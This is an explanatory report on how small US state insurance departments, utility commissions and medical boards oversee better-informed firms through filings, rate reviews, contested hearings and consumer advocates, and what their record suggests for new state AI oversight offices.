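# What Small State Regulators Can Oversee, and What That Implies for AI Oversight Offices

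## State regulators and the size of their staffs

In the United States, state governments do most of the regulating of insurers, doctors, and local electricity, gas and water companies. Each state has an insurance department, a public utility commission and one or more medical boards. Many of these agencies are very small. Wyoming's insurance department had 26 people at the end of 2020, when 1,439 insurers could do business in the state. The largest department, in Texas, had 1,451 people. Both staff counts come from the *Insurance Department Resources Report* (2021), a yearly survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members head these departments.

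Regulated firms have more staff than their regulators, and they also know more about their own costs, risks and conduct. Economists call this second gap *information asymmetry*. An insurer knows how its pricing model works and which claims it has been slow to pay. A utility knows what a new substation cost and whether a cheaper one would have been enough. The regulator is in the position of a driver whose mechanic says her brakes need replacing. She cannot tell by looking, but she can get a second opinion, ask to see the worn parts, or go by what other customers say. Much of what state regulators do is a version of these three checks.

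### Insurance departments

An insurance department's first job is to make sure insurers can pay claims. It also licenses companies and agents, reviews prices and the wording of policies, and handles customers' complaints.

Much of this work starts from a *filing*, a document that a firm must submit to its regulator, such as a proposed price or a financial statement. A tax return is a filing that the taxpayer completes on the tax office's form and by its deadline, and the office may not read it closely. In an *examination*, the regulator goes further, and its staff or contractors go through a firm's records, systems and controls, much as a health inspector checks a restaurant's kitchen. Departments generally examine each insurer every three to five years.

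A state insurance department can fine a company or take away its licence, and with a court order it can seize an insurer that is running out of money. At the end of 2020, state departments were winding up 195 insurers and trying to rescue another 37.

The head of the department is usually called the commissioner. Voters elect the commissioner in 12 of the 56 states and territories that the NAIC covers; elsewhere the commissioner is appointed, and the governor can often end the appointment at will. Some commissioners also have other jobs. Georgia's is the state fire marshal, and New York's supervises banks.

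The insurance industry pays most of the cost of state insurance departments through fees and levies, which are charges on regulated firms that fund their regulator (statutes often call them assessments). In 2020 these charges covered the whole cost of the departments in New York and Delaware, while Mississippi paid for its department entirely from the state's general fund. Even where insurers pay, the legislature normally decides how much the department may spend. According to NAIC (2022), department budgets in 2021 were 0.06% of insurance premiums, or six cents for every $100 that customers paid. Those budgets were about a twentieth of the $29.8 billion the departments collected that year, mostly in taxes on insurers.

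### Utility commissions

A utility commission sets prices for companies whose customers cannot go elsewhere. In Oregon, three commissioners regulate the rates and service of private electricity, gas, telephone and water companies. The governor appoints them and the state senate confirms them, though in some other states voters elect them. A fee of up to 0.45% of each utility's gross revenue pays for most of the agency and comes to about 37 cents a month on each customer's bill, according to the Oregon Legislature's *2025-27 Budget Review*.

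The commission's main power is the rate case, a court-like proceeding in which it decides what a utility may charge. This gives it an advantage that other regulators lack, because a utility that wants to raise its rates must apply to the commission and justify its costs.

Fewer than half of commissioners have a background in an industry they will regulate, according to *People Are the Most Important Part of Regulation in the Decisive Decade*, an undated article from the energy nonprofit RMI, written as the country was recovering from the pandemic. Commissioners therefore rely heavily on their staff, so it matters a good deal who the staff are.

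### Medical boards

Medical boards regulate people rather than companies. A board licenses physicians, and often other professionals such as physician assistants, under a state law usually called the medical practice act. It investigates complaints and can reprimand a doctor, restrict the doctor's practice, or suspend or revoke the licence. Licence fees typically pay for the work. Governors appoint most board members. Most members are doctors, and a smaller number come from the general public.

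Having doctors judge doctors brings in knowledge that few outsiders have. It also raises an obvious worry about *capture*, in which regulation shifts toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. This can happen without bribery, because people will probably be more lenient toward those they regularly deal with and benefit from.

### Staff, money and workload

The best national count is for insurance. Insurance departments employed 10,857 full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full working year) on 31 December 2020 and had budgets of $1.625 billion for fiscal 2021. Later figures suggest that budgets have grown without an increase in staff. Staffing hardly changed between 2021 and 2022, according to PropertyCasualty360's *State insurance departments with the biggest budgets in 2023* (2023), while the departments projected budgets of $1.9 billion for fiscal 2023.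 Official complaints, which are part of the workload, rose from 246,900 in 2020 to 282,567 in 2022 (the latter figure is from NAIC, 2023).

RMI gives a round figure of 8,000 employees for utility commissions nationwide. For medicine, the firm figure is the number of licensees. *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024*, by Young, Pei and colleagues, counted 1,082,187 physicians with active licences, 27% more than in 2010. (The FSMB is the Federation of State Medical Boards.) The census does not count the people who oversee those physicians.

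State budget papers give more recent figures. Washington, a mid-sized state, had 269 people in its insurance office in fiscal 2025 (Washington State Office of Financial Management, *Office of Insurance Commissioner*, 2025). Delaware had 105 (Delaware Department of Insurance, *Fiscal Year 2026 Department of Insurance Commissioner Operating Budget Request*). Delaware is small, but many companies choose it as their legal home. Its department oversees 150 insurers legally based in the state, with $818 billion in assets, or nearly $8 billion per employee (InsuranceNewsNet, *DEPARTMENT OF INSURANCE RELEASES 2025 DATA*). Texas's utility commission had about 200 employees at the end of 2022 to cover electricity, telecommunications and water, The Texas Tribune reported.

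In the table, a "domestic" insurer is one with its legal home in the state. Each department mainly monitors the finances of its own domestic insurers and relies on other states to monitor the other insurers.

| Agency | Staff | Budget | Overseen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance departments, all | 10,857 FTE (end of 2020) | $1.625 billion (fiscal 2021) | 5,929 domestic insurers (2020) | NAIC |
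| New York, insurance only | 742 FTE (end of 2020) | $159.9 million (fiscal 2021) | 555 domestic and 1,179 out-of-state insurers (2020) | NAIC |
| Washington, insurance | 269 FTE (fiscal 2025) | $40.4 million spent (fiscal 2025) | 37 domestic and 1,438 out-of-state insurers (2020) | Washington State Office of Financial Management; NAIC |
| Delaware, insurance | 105 FTE (fiscal 2025) | $32.2 million (fiscal 2025) | 150 domestic and 2,248 other insurers (2025) | Delaware Department of Insurance; InsuranceNewsNet |
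| Utility commissions, all | about 8,000 (undated) | no figure | no figure | RMI |
| Oregon, utilities | 141 FTE (2023–25) | about $67 million over two years | private electricity, gas, telephone and water companies | Oregon Legislature |
| Texas, utilities | about 200 (end of 2022) | no figure | electricity, telecommunications and water companies | The Texas Tribune |
| Medical boards, all | no figure | no figure | 1,082,187 physicians (2024) | Young and colleagues |

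The budget figures need careful reading. Oregon's official total for 2023–25 was $121.6 million, but the table leaves out $54.8 million that the commission passes on to telephone companies in high-cost areas and cannot spend on regulation. Delaware's budget was $11.9 million for fiscal 2021 in the NAIC survey and $32.2 million for fiscal 2025 in its own papers. Its staff hardly changed, so the two figures probably do not cover the same money. New York's insurance staff work inside a larger Department of Financial Services. The state employees' union, PEF, notes in *Department of Financial Services* (2025) that the governor's budget of early 2025 proposed 1,441 people and $471 million for the whole department.

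### How many of them can do the technical work

Headcounts are more misleading than budgets. Of the 10,857 people in insurance departments at the end of 2020, only 259 were actuaries, who assess whether prices and reserves fit the risk. Another 602.5 were financial examiners, and 207.5 were market conduct examiners, who look at how companies sell policies and handle claims. Together, these three groups make up about a tenth of the total. With the analysts who read price filings and financial statements and track market conduct, the share is just under a quarter. The rest includes lawyers, fraud investigators, complaint handlers, licensing clerks and administrators. Much of their work is necessary, and complaint handlers in particular learn things that examiners miss, but most of them could not analyze an insurer's pricing model in detail.

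The specialists are also concentrated in a few states. California, New York and Texas employed 108 of the 259 actuaries. Thirteen states, including Wyoming and Michigan, listed none, although a few may have had one in a supervisory post, which the survey counts separately.

A department's total staff can be a poor guide to its technical capacity. Texas had the largest department in the country, with 1,451 people, but 597 of them were classified as "all other" and about 207 were actuaries, examiners or analysts. New York had half as many staff but about 341 people in those jobs.

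Delaware's payroll, by contrast, understates the staff available to its regulator. Although the state has many insurers, the regulator had no financial examiners on its payroll and no actuary outside the supervisory grade. Its 131 contractors, who outnumbered its entire permanent staff, included 32 financial examiners and 24 actuaries.

Spending follows a similar pattern. In fiscal 2025, Washington's insurance office spent about a third of its money on supervising companies and reviewing rates and policy forms. It spent more than 40% on consumer protection and most of the rest on administration.

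The national figure for utility commissions cannot be broken down this way, because RMI does not count engineers and accountants separately from other staff. Texas offers suggestive evidence, though. The state's Sunset Advisory Commission, which evaluates Texas agencies, reviewed the utility commission after the deadly grid failure of 2021 and found that it needed money for a team to analyse industry data. A commission without such a team has to rely largely on the companies' own analysis of their data.

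### Why compare them with AI offices, and where the comparison is weak

States have begun to assign small new offices to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. New York has placed its office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. These offices have almost no record of their own, so the nearest available evidence of what a small staff can oversee is probably the long record of older state agencies, which have also regulated firms that were richer, better staffed and better informed than the agencies themselves.

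This evidence still comes from insurance and utilities, which are old businesses that change more slowly than AI. A power line lasts for decades, and a life insurance policy may too, so an examiner who learned the trade ten years ago still knows most of it. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a method of testing them can become outdated before a new employee has mastered it. Insurers change too, and one of the newer parts of their business is in dispute. *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a September 2026 reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren in which the NAIC defended its supervision of insurers' investments in private credit (loans made outside the banks and public markets) and of Wall Street's growing influence over the industry.

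Licensing is the other weak point in comparing these regulators with AI offices. An insurer or a doctor who loses a licence has to stop work, and a utility cannot move its wires to another state and needs permission to raise its regulated prices. These firms therefore have good reason to answer a regulator's letter promptly, whatever the law requires. No state makes an AI developer obtain a licence before it trains or releases a model, so a state AI office cannot threaten to revoke one. It does have far fewer firms to watch than even Wyoming's insurance department, which helps a small staff. But where an insurance department succeeds because companies fear displeasing it, an AI office should not count on the same result. The departments' failures are a better guide to what an AI office can do. If a department could not find out what it needed to know even with the power to close the firm,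 an AI office of the same size would probably do no better.

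## Reviewing what companies file: insurance rates and pricing models

A home or car insurer that wants to change its prices in a state must send the insurance department a rate filing, which sets out the new prices and the data and calculations behind them. The filing narrows the gap between what the insurer knows and what the department knows, and it takes the department little effort because the insurer prepares most of the material. New state AI laws use the same method when they require developers to write safety frameworks.

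### From submission to decision

The insurer normally files through an online system that the states share. The filing contains the proposed rates, the rules for applying them, several years of premiums and claims, and an actuary's memorandum explaining how the company calculated the rates from the data. An analyst checks that nothing is missing, and then an actuary reads the filing. In a department without an actuary, another analyst or a contractor is more likely to read it.

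Most states require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An inadequate rate is too low to cover future claims. Under an unfairly discriminatory rate, customers who cost the insurer the same pay different prices. To apply this test, the actuary checks that the claims data are complete and include a reasonable estimate for claims still open, and that one bad storm year does not distort the average. She also reviews the *trend*, which is how much more expensive the company expects claims to become each year, and the amounts the company has added for expenses and profit.

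If something seems wrong, she sends written questions and the company answers, often over several rounds. The department then approves or rejects the filing. A company that expects to lose often amends or withdraws its filing first, so a low number of rejections does not mean a department is lax.

### What one assumption can do

A hypothetical insurer collects $100 million a year at its current prices. Its claims cost $65 million in the latest year, and the new prices will apply, on average, two years later. Expenses take 25% of premiums and the company wants a 5% profit, which leaves 70% for claims.

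If claims grow by 4% a year, they will reach 65 × 1.04², or $70.3 million. The insurer then needs 70.3 ÷ 0.70, or $100.4 million, in premiums, so the indicated rate increase is 0.4%. The table shows how changing one assumption affects that figure.

| Yearly trend | Expenses | Expected claims | Left for claims | Indicated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25% | $70.3 million | 70% | +0.4% |
| 7% | 25% | $74.4 million | 70% | +6.3% |
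| 4% | 22% | $70.3 million | 73% | −3.7% |

Raising the trend from 4% to 7% adds nearly $6 million a year to customers' bills. The reviewer can see this assumption and test it by recalculating the trend from the claims history in the filing or comparing it with what rival insurers filed that year. Often she will find both figures defensible, because five years of data point to 4% and the last two point to 7%. She can still argue for the lower figure, and a company that wants a quick approval may accept it.

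Expenses are harder to judge. Suppose that ten points of the 25% are a fee to a company with the same owners, and that the services cost only seven. If the filing used the true cost, it would show that the insurer should cut its prices by 3.7%. The filing reports the fee accurately, but the reviewer does not have the books that show the sister company's costs. She also cannot tell from the totals whether the insurer has set aside too much for open claims. Someone has to go through the claim files to find that out.

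### Who bears the cost of delay

A reviewer's leverage depends on whether the company can charge the new rate during the review. Under *prior approval*, the company must wait until the department accepts the rate. Delay costs the company money, so it has a reason to answer questions quickly and fully. Under *file-and-use* rules, the company submits the rate and can start charging it at once or after a short wait, unless the department objects. Delay then puts the department at a disadvantage, because customers may already be paying the new price while it prepares its case. File-and-use does help a small staff in one way, because reviewers can let routine filings through and spend their time on unusual ones.

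Under a *deemer provision*, a filing that needs prior approval counts as approved if the department has not acted by a deadline. An understaffed department therefore approves by default any filing it doesn't reach in time. The deadline is often less strict in practice. California's is 60 days after public notice, but insurers have commonly waived it because the department could otherwise send the filing to a formal hearing. Florida lets a company either file 90 days ahead and treat the lack of a response as approval, or start charging the new rate first, file within 30 days, and risk having to pay refunds.

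### When the filing is a model

Rate filings used to consist mainly of a base price and some tables, which a reviewer could check by hand. Insurers now set many home and car prices with predictive models, usually generalized linear models (GLMs). A GLM typically estimates a multiplier for each characteristic of the customer or property and multiplies them together. An insurer that buys consumer data may have thousands of characteristics to choose from.

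In a draft white paper, the NAIC (2020) admitted that new techniques were leaving many regulators without the tools to review the models effectively. It described reviewers asking insurers questions and learning from the answers. This is a reasonable way to learn a new technique, but it makes regulators depend on the companies they review to explain it.

Real filings often contain trade secrets, so one of the best public examples is a fictional car insurance filing with 30 known faults, described in *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?* (Perez and Kloese, 2026). Perez and Kloese are among the NAIC actuaries who review models for states that ask, though each state makes its own decision. They generated a million made-up records with 12 characteristics that affected claims and 100 that were random noise. Then they picked the three noise variables with the best statistical scores and labeled them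 as recent purchases of a Fender guitar, a Coldplay ticket and an actuarial seminar.

The Coldplay ticket and seminar variables passed every statistical test in the filing. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of every hundred worthless variables will pass by luck. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many variables the company tried, but the filing left that number out.

Other faults in the fake filing were easier to see. It had no concert data for three in ten customers and charged them as if they had bought tickets. Regulators have seen something similar in practice. Minutes of an NAIC task force record a discussion of insurers that assign rating factors to a category labelled "unknown". The fake filing also tested the model's predictions on the same data used to build it, which makes almost any model look good. The certifier, apparently a dog, had no qualification beyond three years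 of working closely with an actuary.

The fake filing ran to 40 pages, while real ones can run to thousands. Perez and Kloese also gave it to four AI systems, which found between 2 and 14 of the 30 faults. When the actuaries rewrote their instructions with more specific questions, the systems found between 10 and 14. But much of that improvement came from adding questions about faults the actuaries already knew were there, which a reviewer of a real filing could not do. Newer systems, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, would probably do better.

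Departments also review some models more closely than others. The NAIC sorts information about a model into levels, starting with its structure, data, assumptions and fit. Reviewers typically ask for the most detailed level, which covers the model's basic building blocks, only when they have serious concerns about the rates (NAIC 2024). This is probably the right policy with so few actuaries, but a well-hidden fault may never prompt the closer review that would expose it.

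### Vendors that the department does not license

Many insurers buy their models, or the data that go into them, from outside vendors. The vendor has no insurance licence to lose and may treat how its product works as a trade secret. The insurer may not understand the product well. A Nevada regulator described insurers using a vendor's records of drivers' violations from several states without understanding what Nevada law allowed them to charge for.

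In December 2025 an NAIC working group proposed that vendors register with state insurance departments before insurers could use their products. The draft, reproduced in the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026), covered pricing, claims, marketing, fraud detection and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms). It would have let regulators reject individual models or datasets.

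The group received 23 comment letters, and many opposed compulsory registration. Gyger and Bayerle (2026), writing for the life insurers' trade association in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*, said they knew of no insurance code that allowed such a requirement. They also expected some vendors to leave the insurance market, especially those selling general technology. AHIP, which represents health insurers, wanted an exemption for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini because their makers would probably refuse to register. A trade group for insurance technology companies argued that small vendors, unlike large ones, could not absorb the fixed costs. Property insurers worried that rivals or litigants would obtain vendors' secrets.

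In their letters, several companies also doubted that regulators had the staff for the job. These companies would benefit from lighter oversight, but their argument is hard to dismiss. A representative of Verisk, a large vendor, told the working group that there were probably hundreds of data and model vendors and potentially thousands. The departments have few actuaries to review that many. A consumer advocate answered that a light registration process would take vendors little more effort than the forms they already fill in for new clients.

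The second draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), gave the industry much of what it wanted. It appeared on 8 July and covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes home and car policies. Vendors may choose whether to register, and the NAIC would run a single registry. A vendor that registers must describe how it governs its models and data, disclose which insurers buy them, report material changes and answer regulators' questions by set deadlines. A senior executive must attest each year that the vendor's products comply with the law in every state where insurers use them. Insurers remain fully responsible for their own compliance.

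The July draft keeps one strong power. A regulator may forbid insurers to use a product if its vendor will not provide information about it. The regulator has little direct authority over vendors, but it can act through their customers, the insurers it licenses. For a small agency, this power is probably more useful than the registry.

Making registration voluntary may weaken the confidentiality vendors want. *Next Round of Testing*, an account of the discussions by the law firm Carlton Fields, raised the possibility that voluntary submissions would fall outside regulators' examination powers and lose the confidentiality that comes with those powers. Under the July draft, the NAIC would share confidential material only with states that have the authority to protect it, and some states may need new laws to gain that authority.

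The working group heard more comments on 12 August. Nevada's regulators argued that a model's mathematics could stay secret, but that consumers should be able to find out when an outside model affected them and what data it used, so that they could correct errors. According to Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026), a smaller team was to revise the draft for possible adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting. The NAIC scheduled a session of the group at that meeting for 16 November. Adopting the vendor framework would not by itself give any state new legal powers. The NAIC is also piloting a questionnaire on insurers' own use of AI.

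### What Florida's insurers paid their affiliates

In 2020 Florida's Office of Insurance Regulation hired consultants to study fees like the one in the last row of the table. Many Florida home insurers hand their daily operations to a managing general agent (MGA), which issues policies and handles claims for a share of the premium. The same owners often control both companies. The state restricts the dividends an insurer can pay its owners, to protect the money it needs to pay claims. But fees to a sister company only have to be "fair and reasonable", a phrase that Florida's statutes did not define.

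*Affiliated Fee Analysis Executive Summary* (Moenck, 2022) covers 53 insurers from 2017 to 2019. The insurers made a combined profit of $61 million, while their affiliates made about $14 billion. Those totals later made headlines, but a few very large companies distort them. Without one insurer, the insurers' profit becomes a loss of $432 million, and without two national groups, the affiliates' profit falls to $1.8 billion.

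The findings on individual companies are more useful. Of 35 insurers that operated in a single state or region, the consultants judged that 19 had fees that were not fair and reasonable, and they could not judge another five because the information was incomplete. The MGAs' share of premiums ranged from 20% to 34%. At ten insurers, the MGAs made a profit of $130 million even after forgiving $208 million in fees. Moenck warned that owners could use such fees to get around the limits on dividends.

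Ordinary review had missed this partly because the insurers' own reports were unreliable. Figures for payments to affiliates were inconsistent within the accounts, and some related companies were missing from the list of affiliates. Some insurers declined to provide information. But the consultants worked largely from financial statements and other documents that the office already had or could request, and state rules already required insurers to submit their management contracts for review. The study had the advantage of comparing 53 companies, whereas a reviewer reading one filing at a time sees only a 30% fee and the company's reasons for it.

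WLRN (2025) reported that the office left the study in draft and did not give it to legislators, because it was "not a formal examination report". Later in 2022 the legislature made it harder to sue insurers. The study became public only after a records request by the Tampa Bay Times and the Miami Herald. A reporter interviewed for WUSF's *Florida-based insurers lost millions while affiliate companies made billions* (2025) said that the state's reports on failed insurers had mostly found inflated payments to affiliates. If so, the regulator had good reason to look across the industry sooner.

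In InsuranceNewsNet's *Florida insurers claimed losses while making money for investors*, the office said in its defence that the study came before it had any supervision over MGAs. That is a fair point about its powers, but it does not explain the secrecy. A defender of the insurers told the Miami Herald that none of them had moved money to affiliates as a deliberate strategy. Legal changes in 2022 allowed the office to examine an MGA as if it were the insurer and to demand any information it considered necessary about affiliate fees.

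Florida insurers still paid affiliates $1.8 billion in 2023, according to Weiss Ratings figures in FOX 13's *Insurance payments and the call for reform*, but that total does not show how much was unreasonable. A 2026 bill described in an analysis on file with the Florida Senate would put the burden on insurers to document that every payment to an affiliate was fair. Another Florida Senate bill would have the office hire an independent reviewer every year, in effect making the 2022 study annual.

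### Whether strict review changes prices

In *Effects of Prior Approval Rate Regulation of Auto Insurance* (2002), the insurance economist Scott Harrington used data from 1972 to 1998 and found little difference, on average, between states with prior approval and other states in the share of premiums that insurers paid out in claims. If strict review removed excess profit, that share should have been higher in states with prior approval. Those states did have more drivers in the pools of last resort, which cover people whom ordinary insurers turn away.

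In home insurance, the effect on prices seems to be larger. Sangmin Oh, Ishita Sen and Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva found in *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (2022) that after heavy losses, insurers raised their rates less often and by less in strictly regulated states. After losing money in strict states, the same insurers raised rates in lightly regulated ones. Customers in lightly regulated states therefore seem to pay for part of what strict review saves residents of other states.

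Insurers say that slow review forces them to sell at a loss, so eventually they stop selling. Their main example is California, where State Farm stopped taking new applications for home insurance in May 2023. It blamed construction costs, catastrophe risk and the price of reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. At the time, California didn't let insurers set home insurance rates using reinsurance costs or forward-looking wildfire models. So the complaint had some merit, but it was about the rules themselves as well as slow review. Delay is also unlikely to explain every exit. Florida's office has 90 days to act on a filing, yet three of the 53 insurers in Moenck's study were in liquidation by 2022.

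Still, if the hypothetical insurer does need its 6.3% increase, every six months of delay costs it about $3 million. A department with too few actuaries imposes that cost on companies with honest filings, and it may still miss the fee that should have led to a price cut.

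## Contested hearings: how utility commissions get at the facts

An insurance department's actuary mostly reviews a filing alone. When an electric utility asks to raise its prices, other parties also review its filing, and some oppose it. These parties have lawyers, experts and a legal right to the company's documents. This helps a small commission a great deal because its staff don't have to find every fault themselves.

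### From application to order

A utility starts a rate case by filing its accounts, its engineering studies and the prices it wants. The figures usually cover a *test year*, a past or future twelve-month period that stands in for the years the new prices will last. The commission's staff then audit the books for costs that customers should not pay, such as lobbying, or a one-off storm repair recorded as a yearly expense.

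Outside parties, called *intervenors*, can ask to join the case. They typically include a state consumer advocate and associations of large industrial customers. Once the commission admits them, they can use *discovery*, the right of parties to demand documents and answers from one another. An intervenor might ask for every bid the utility received for a new substation. If the utility refuses, the intervenor can ask the judge to order it to respond. Lawyers and experts can often read even trade secrets after signing a confidentiality agreement.

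Each party then files written testimony from its experts, and the others file rebuttals. Commission staff often testify too. In Maryland, they testify under oath and criticize the positions of parties that often employ nationally recognized experts, according to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Response to Department of Legislative Services Budget Analysis* (2025). At the hearing, lawyers cross-examine the witnesses. Suppose an engineer wrote that a substation was overloaded, but the advocate obtained utility readings in discovery that show spare capacity. The engineer may have to explain the discrepancy.

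Many cases end in a settlement, which the commission can accept or reject. Otherwise the commissioners vote on a written order. They must base it on the evidence, and a court can overturn an order that the evidence doesn't reasonably support. This gives even a very small intervenor some influence, because the commission must give a reason if it rejects the intervenor's argument.

A 2006 case in Illinois shows what this can achieve. Commonwealth Edison asked for another $337 million a year and a return of 11% for its shareholders. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission allowed 10.045% (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013, *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*).

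### The revenue formula

Most of the argument in a rate case is about one of the terms in this formula:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital invested)

Depreciation pays the utility back for its equipment over the equipment's life. The capital invested, or *rate base*, is roughly what the utility has spent on equipment and not yet recovered. The allowed return covers interest for lenders and profit for shareholders. The commission can find the interest rate in the utility's loan terms, but nobody can look up how much profit shareholders need before they will invest. The experts disagree most about that figure, the *return on equity*.

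Suppose a utility has a million customers and $4 billion invested, half of it borrowed at 5% and half from shareholders. The table shows its allowed revenue at two returns on equity, with a 21% tax on profits.

| $ million a year | 10% return on equity | 9.5% return on equity |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 900.0 | 900.0 |
| Depreciation | 160.0 | 160.0 |
| Income tax | 53.2 | 50.5 |
| Interest to lenders | 100.0 | 100.0 |
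| Profit for shareholders | 200.0 | 190.0 |
| **Allowed revenue** | **1,413.2** | **1,400.5** |

The extra half a percentage point costs customers $12.7 million a year, or about $13 each. Electric utilities went through a rate review every 3.6 years on average between 1980 and 2007, so customers would pay about $46 million extra before the next one. No household would hire a lawyer over $13 a year, but the utility can afford to spend a good deal defending $10 million a year in profit.

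### Why a utility gains from high costs

Prices stay fixed between rate cases, so if a utility persuades the commission that it needs $900 million for operations and then spends $880 million, it keeps the difference. This gives it a reason to make its costs look high in the test year. If the commission detects the exaggeration, the utility is usually no worse off than if it had been honest.

A utility can also profit by building too much. If shareholders would accept an 8% return and the commission allows 10%, they earn an extra $1 million a year on every $100 million of new equipment, assuming they fund half of it. Repairing the old equipment may be cheaper, but repairs are an operating cost and earn no return. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962.

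Later economists asked whether a regulator could get a firm to reveal its costs by offering it a choice of contracts. David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out one version in 1982, and Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed another. Suppose a utility's yearly costs are either $80 million or $100 million. Both are equally likely, and only the utility knows which is true. Its managers could cut $10 million from either figure, but the effort would be as unwelcome to them as losing $4 million.

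If the commission repays whatever the utility spends, the managers make no effort to cut costs, and customers pay $90 million on average. A fixed payment of $95 million would get the managers to cut costs and be enough for a high-cost utility, but a low-cost utility would receive the same payment and come out $21 million ahead.

The commission can instead let the utility choose between a fixed payment of $75 million and repayment of its actual costs. A low-cost utility takes the fixed payment, cuts its spending to $70 million and comes out $1 million ahead after accounting for the effort of cutting. A high-cost utility would lose money on that contract, so it asks for repayment. The choice reveals which kind of firm it is, and customers pay $87.5 million on average. To learn this, the commission has to accept that the low-cost firm earns extra profit and that the high-cost firm no longer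 has a reason to find savings.

Here we assume, as Laffont and Tirole did, that the regulator can check what the firm spent. Baron and Myerson took the harder case, in which the regulator can never check. To discourage firms from exaggerating their costs, the regulator then has to make any firm that claims high costs sell less at a higher price. This hurts customers even when the claim is true.

Britain's energy regulator has offered electricity networks menus of this kind. But a regulator has to know the plausible range of costs to write a good menu, and a small staff often does not. American commissions have mostly kept the rate case, in which the utility's opponents try to find its true costs.

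### Paying for an opponent

Since the early 1970s, 33 states have set up public consumer advocates to represent customers in utility cases. Legislatures did so because individual customers could not realistically take part in such complicated proceedings, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*. In 2009 the average office had only 10 to 15 people and a budget of $1–2 million, but it had the right to see everything the utility filed, call its own witnesses and appeal to the courts.

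Fremeth and colleagues examined 1,349 rate reviews of 186 electric utilities from 1980 to 2007, controlling for interest rates, fuel costs, state politics and lasting differences between states. In states with a consumer advocate, commissions allowed a return on equity about 0.45 percentage points lower. For an average utility, that came to $7.9 million a year, several times the cost of the advocate's office. Utilities in those states were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review in a given year, probably because some put off asking for more money.

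States that create advocates may also be tougher on utilities for other reasons, so the three economists used whether a state had an ombudsman for complaints about government to predict whether it had an advocate. The estimated effect rose to 0.83 points. But a state with an ombudsman may well be tough on utilities in other ways, so the lower estimate is safer.

The lower return saved a household only about $6 a year. Households seem to have gained more, about $42 a year, because advocates got commissions to shift costs from households to businesses. The $42 estimate is shaky because only three states created an advocate in the years it covers. Still, advocates also fight over who pays. In Ontario, which had no public advocate, big industrial and commercial customers dominated the consumer side of hearings, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector*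 (2016).

Fremeth and colleagues found no clear effect of the commission's staff size on the allowed return. *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs* (Fremeth and Holburn, 2010) looked instead at whether rates went up or down, using 947 increases and 218 decreases between 1980 and 2000. In a typical year, a utility had a 24% chance of an increase and a 5% chance of a decrease. The table shows how those chances changed. "Much larger" and "more experienced" mean one standard deviation above average, which for experience is nearly three more years in office.

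| Condition | Chance of an increase | Chance of a decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger commission staff | no clear effect | +1.2 points |
| More experienced commissioners | −2.3 points | +1.9 points |
| State has a consumer advocate | −10.2 points | no clear effect |

Fremeth and Holburn could not observe what regulators knew, so they inferred it from experience and staffing. But their explanation for the last row is persuasive. A utility that asks for an increase has to disclose its accounts, which the advocate can then challenge. When costs fall, the utility doesn't file, so the advocate has no case in which to demand documents. In North Carolina, the commission had noticed nothing until an employee in Duke Energy's accounting department alleged that the company had understated its regulated income by $124 million from 1998 to 2000.

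The records a utility turns over in discovery can also be false. FirstEnergy had entered lobbying money from the Ohio bribery case as ordinary expenses, and a federal audit, not a rate case, found the entries.

Some intervenors are private groups, and how much they can do depends on their funding. California partly addresses this by letting its commission order a utility to pay the reasonable costs of a customer group that makes a substantial contribution to a decision and could not otherwise afford to take part. The utility then recovers the money from customers. The group must still cover its costs up front, without knowing whether the commission will later find its contribution useful.

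In New York, private groups have taken on more of the work of examining utilities' proposals. *New York's Energy Transition Faces a Staffing Shortage* (Kinniburgh, 2024) reports that the Public Utility Law Project, a nonprofit that used to join two or three rate cases a year, had joined seven by August 2024. A small climate group raised thousands of dollars for an independent review of a heating network that National Grid wanted to build in Brooklyn. After the review, the state's utility regulator told National Grid to revise the plan significantly. The group's director asked why it had to pay for the review when taxpayers already fund experts at the agency.

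More opponents also make more work for the commission. Over a decade, the number of parties in New York rate cases nearly doubled, and major cases went from 11 months to an average of 16. Agency staff sometimes had to deal with hundreds of thousands of pages. Even when an opponent finds the important document, someone at the commission still has to understand it.

### Returns that stay too high

If hearings work well, allowed returns should roughly follow the *cost of capital*, the return investors need before they will put in their money. When interest rates fall, both should fall. *Regulated equity returns* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) compared the returns allowed in 1,596 electric rate cases with the yield on ten-year government bonds. In 1980 commissions allowed shareholders 2.77 percentage points more than the bonds paid. By 2018 the gap was 6.68 points.

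A riskier business would justify a larger gap, so Rode and Fischbeck tested whether risk explained it, using the finance model that many commissions say they use. Utilities had less debt than before, their assets had become less risky, and investors were asking for less extra return on shares in general. All three changes should have narrowed the gap. Rode and Fischbeck also noticed that returns seemed to stick at around 10%, as if commissioners were reluctant to go below a round number.

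*Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026) estimates the excess cost to American electricity and gas customers at $7 billion a year. It also finds that a return one percentage point higher is associated with 2–4% more capital, as Averch and Johnson would have expected. But most of the $7 billion comes from the high return itself, and only a little from extra building.

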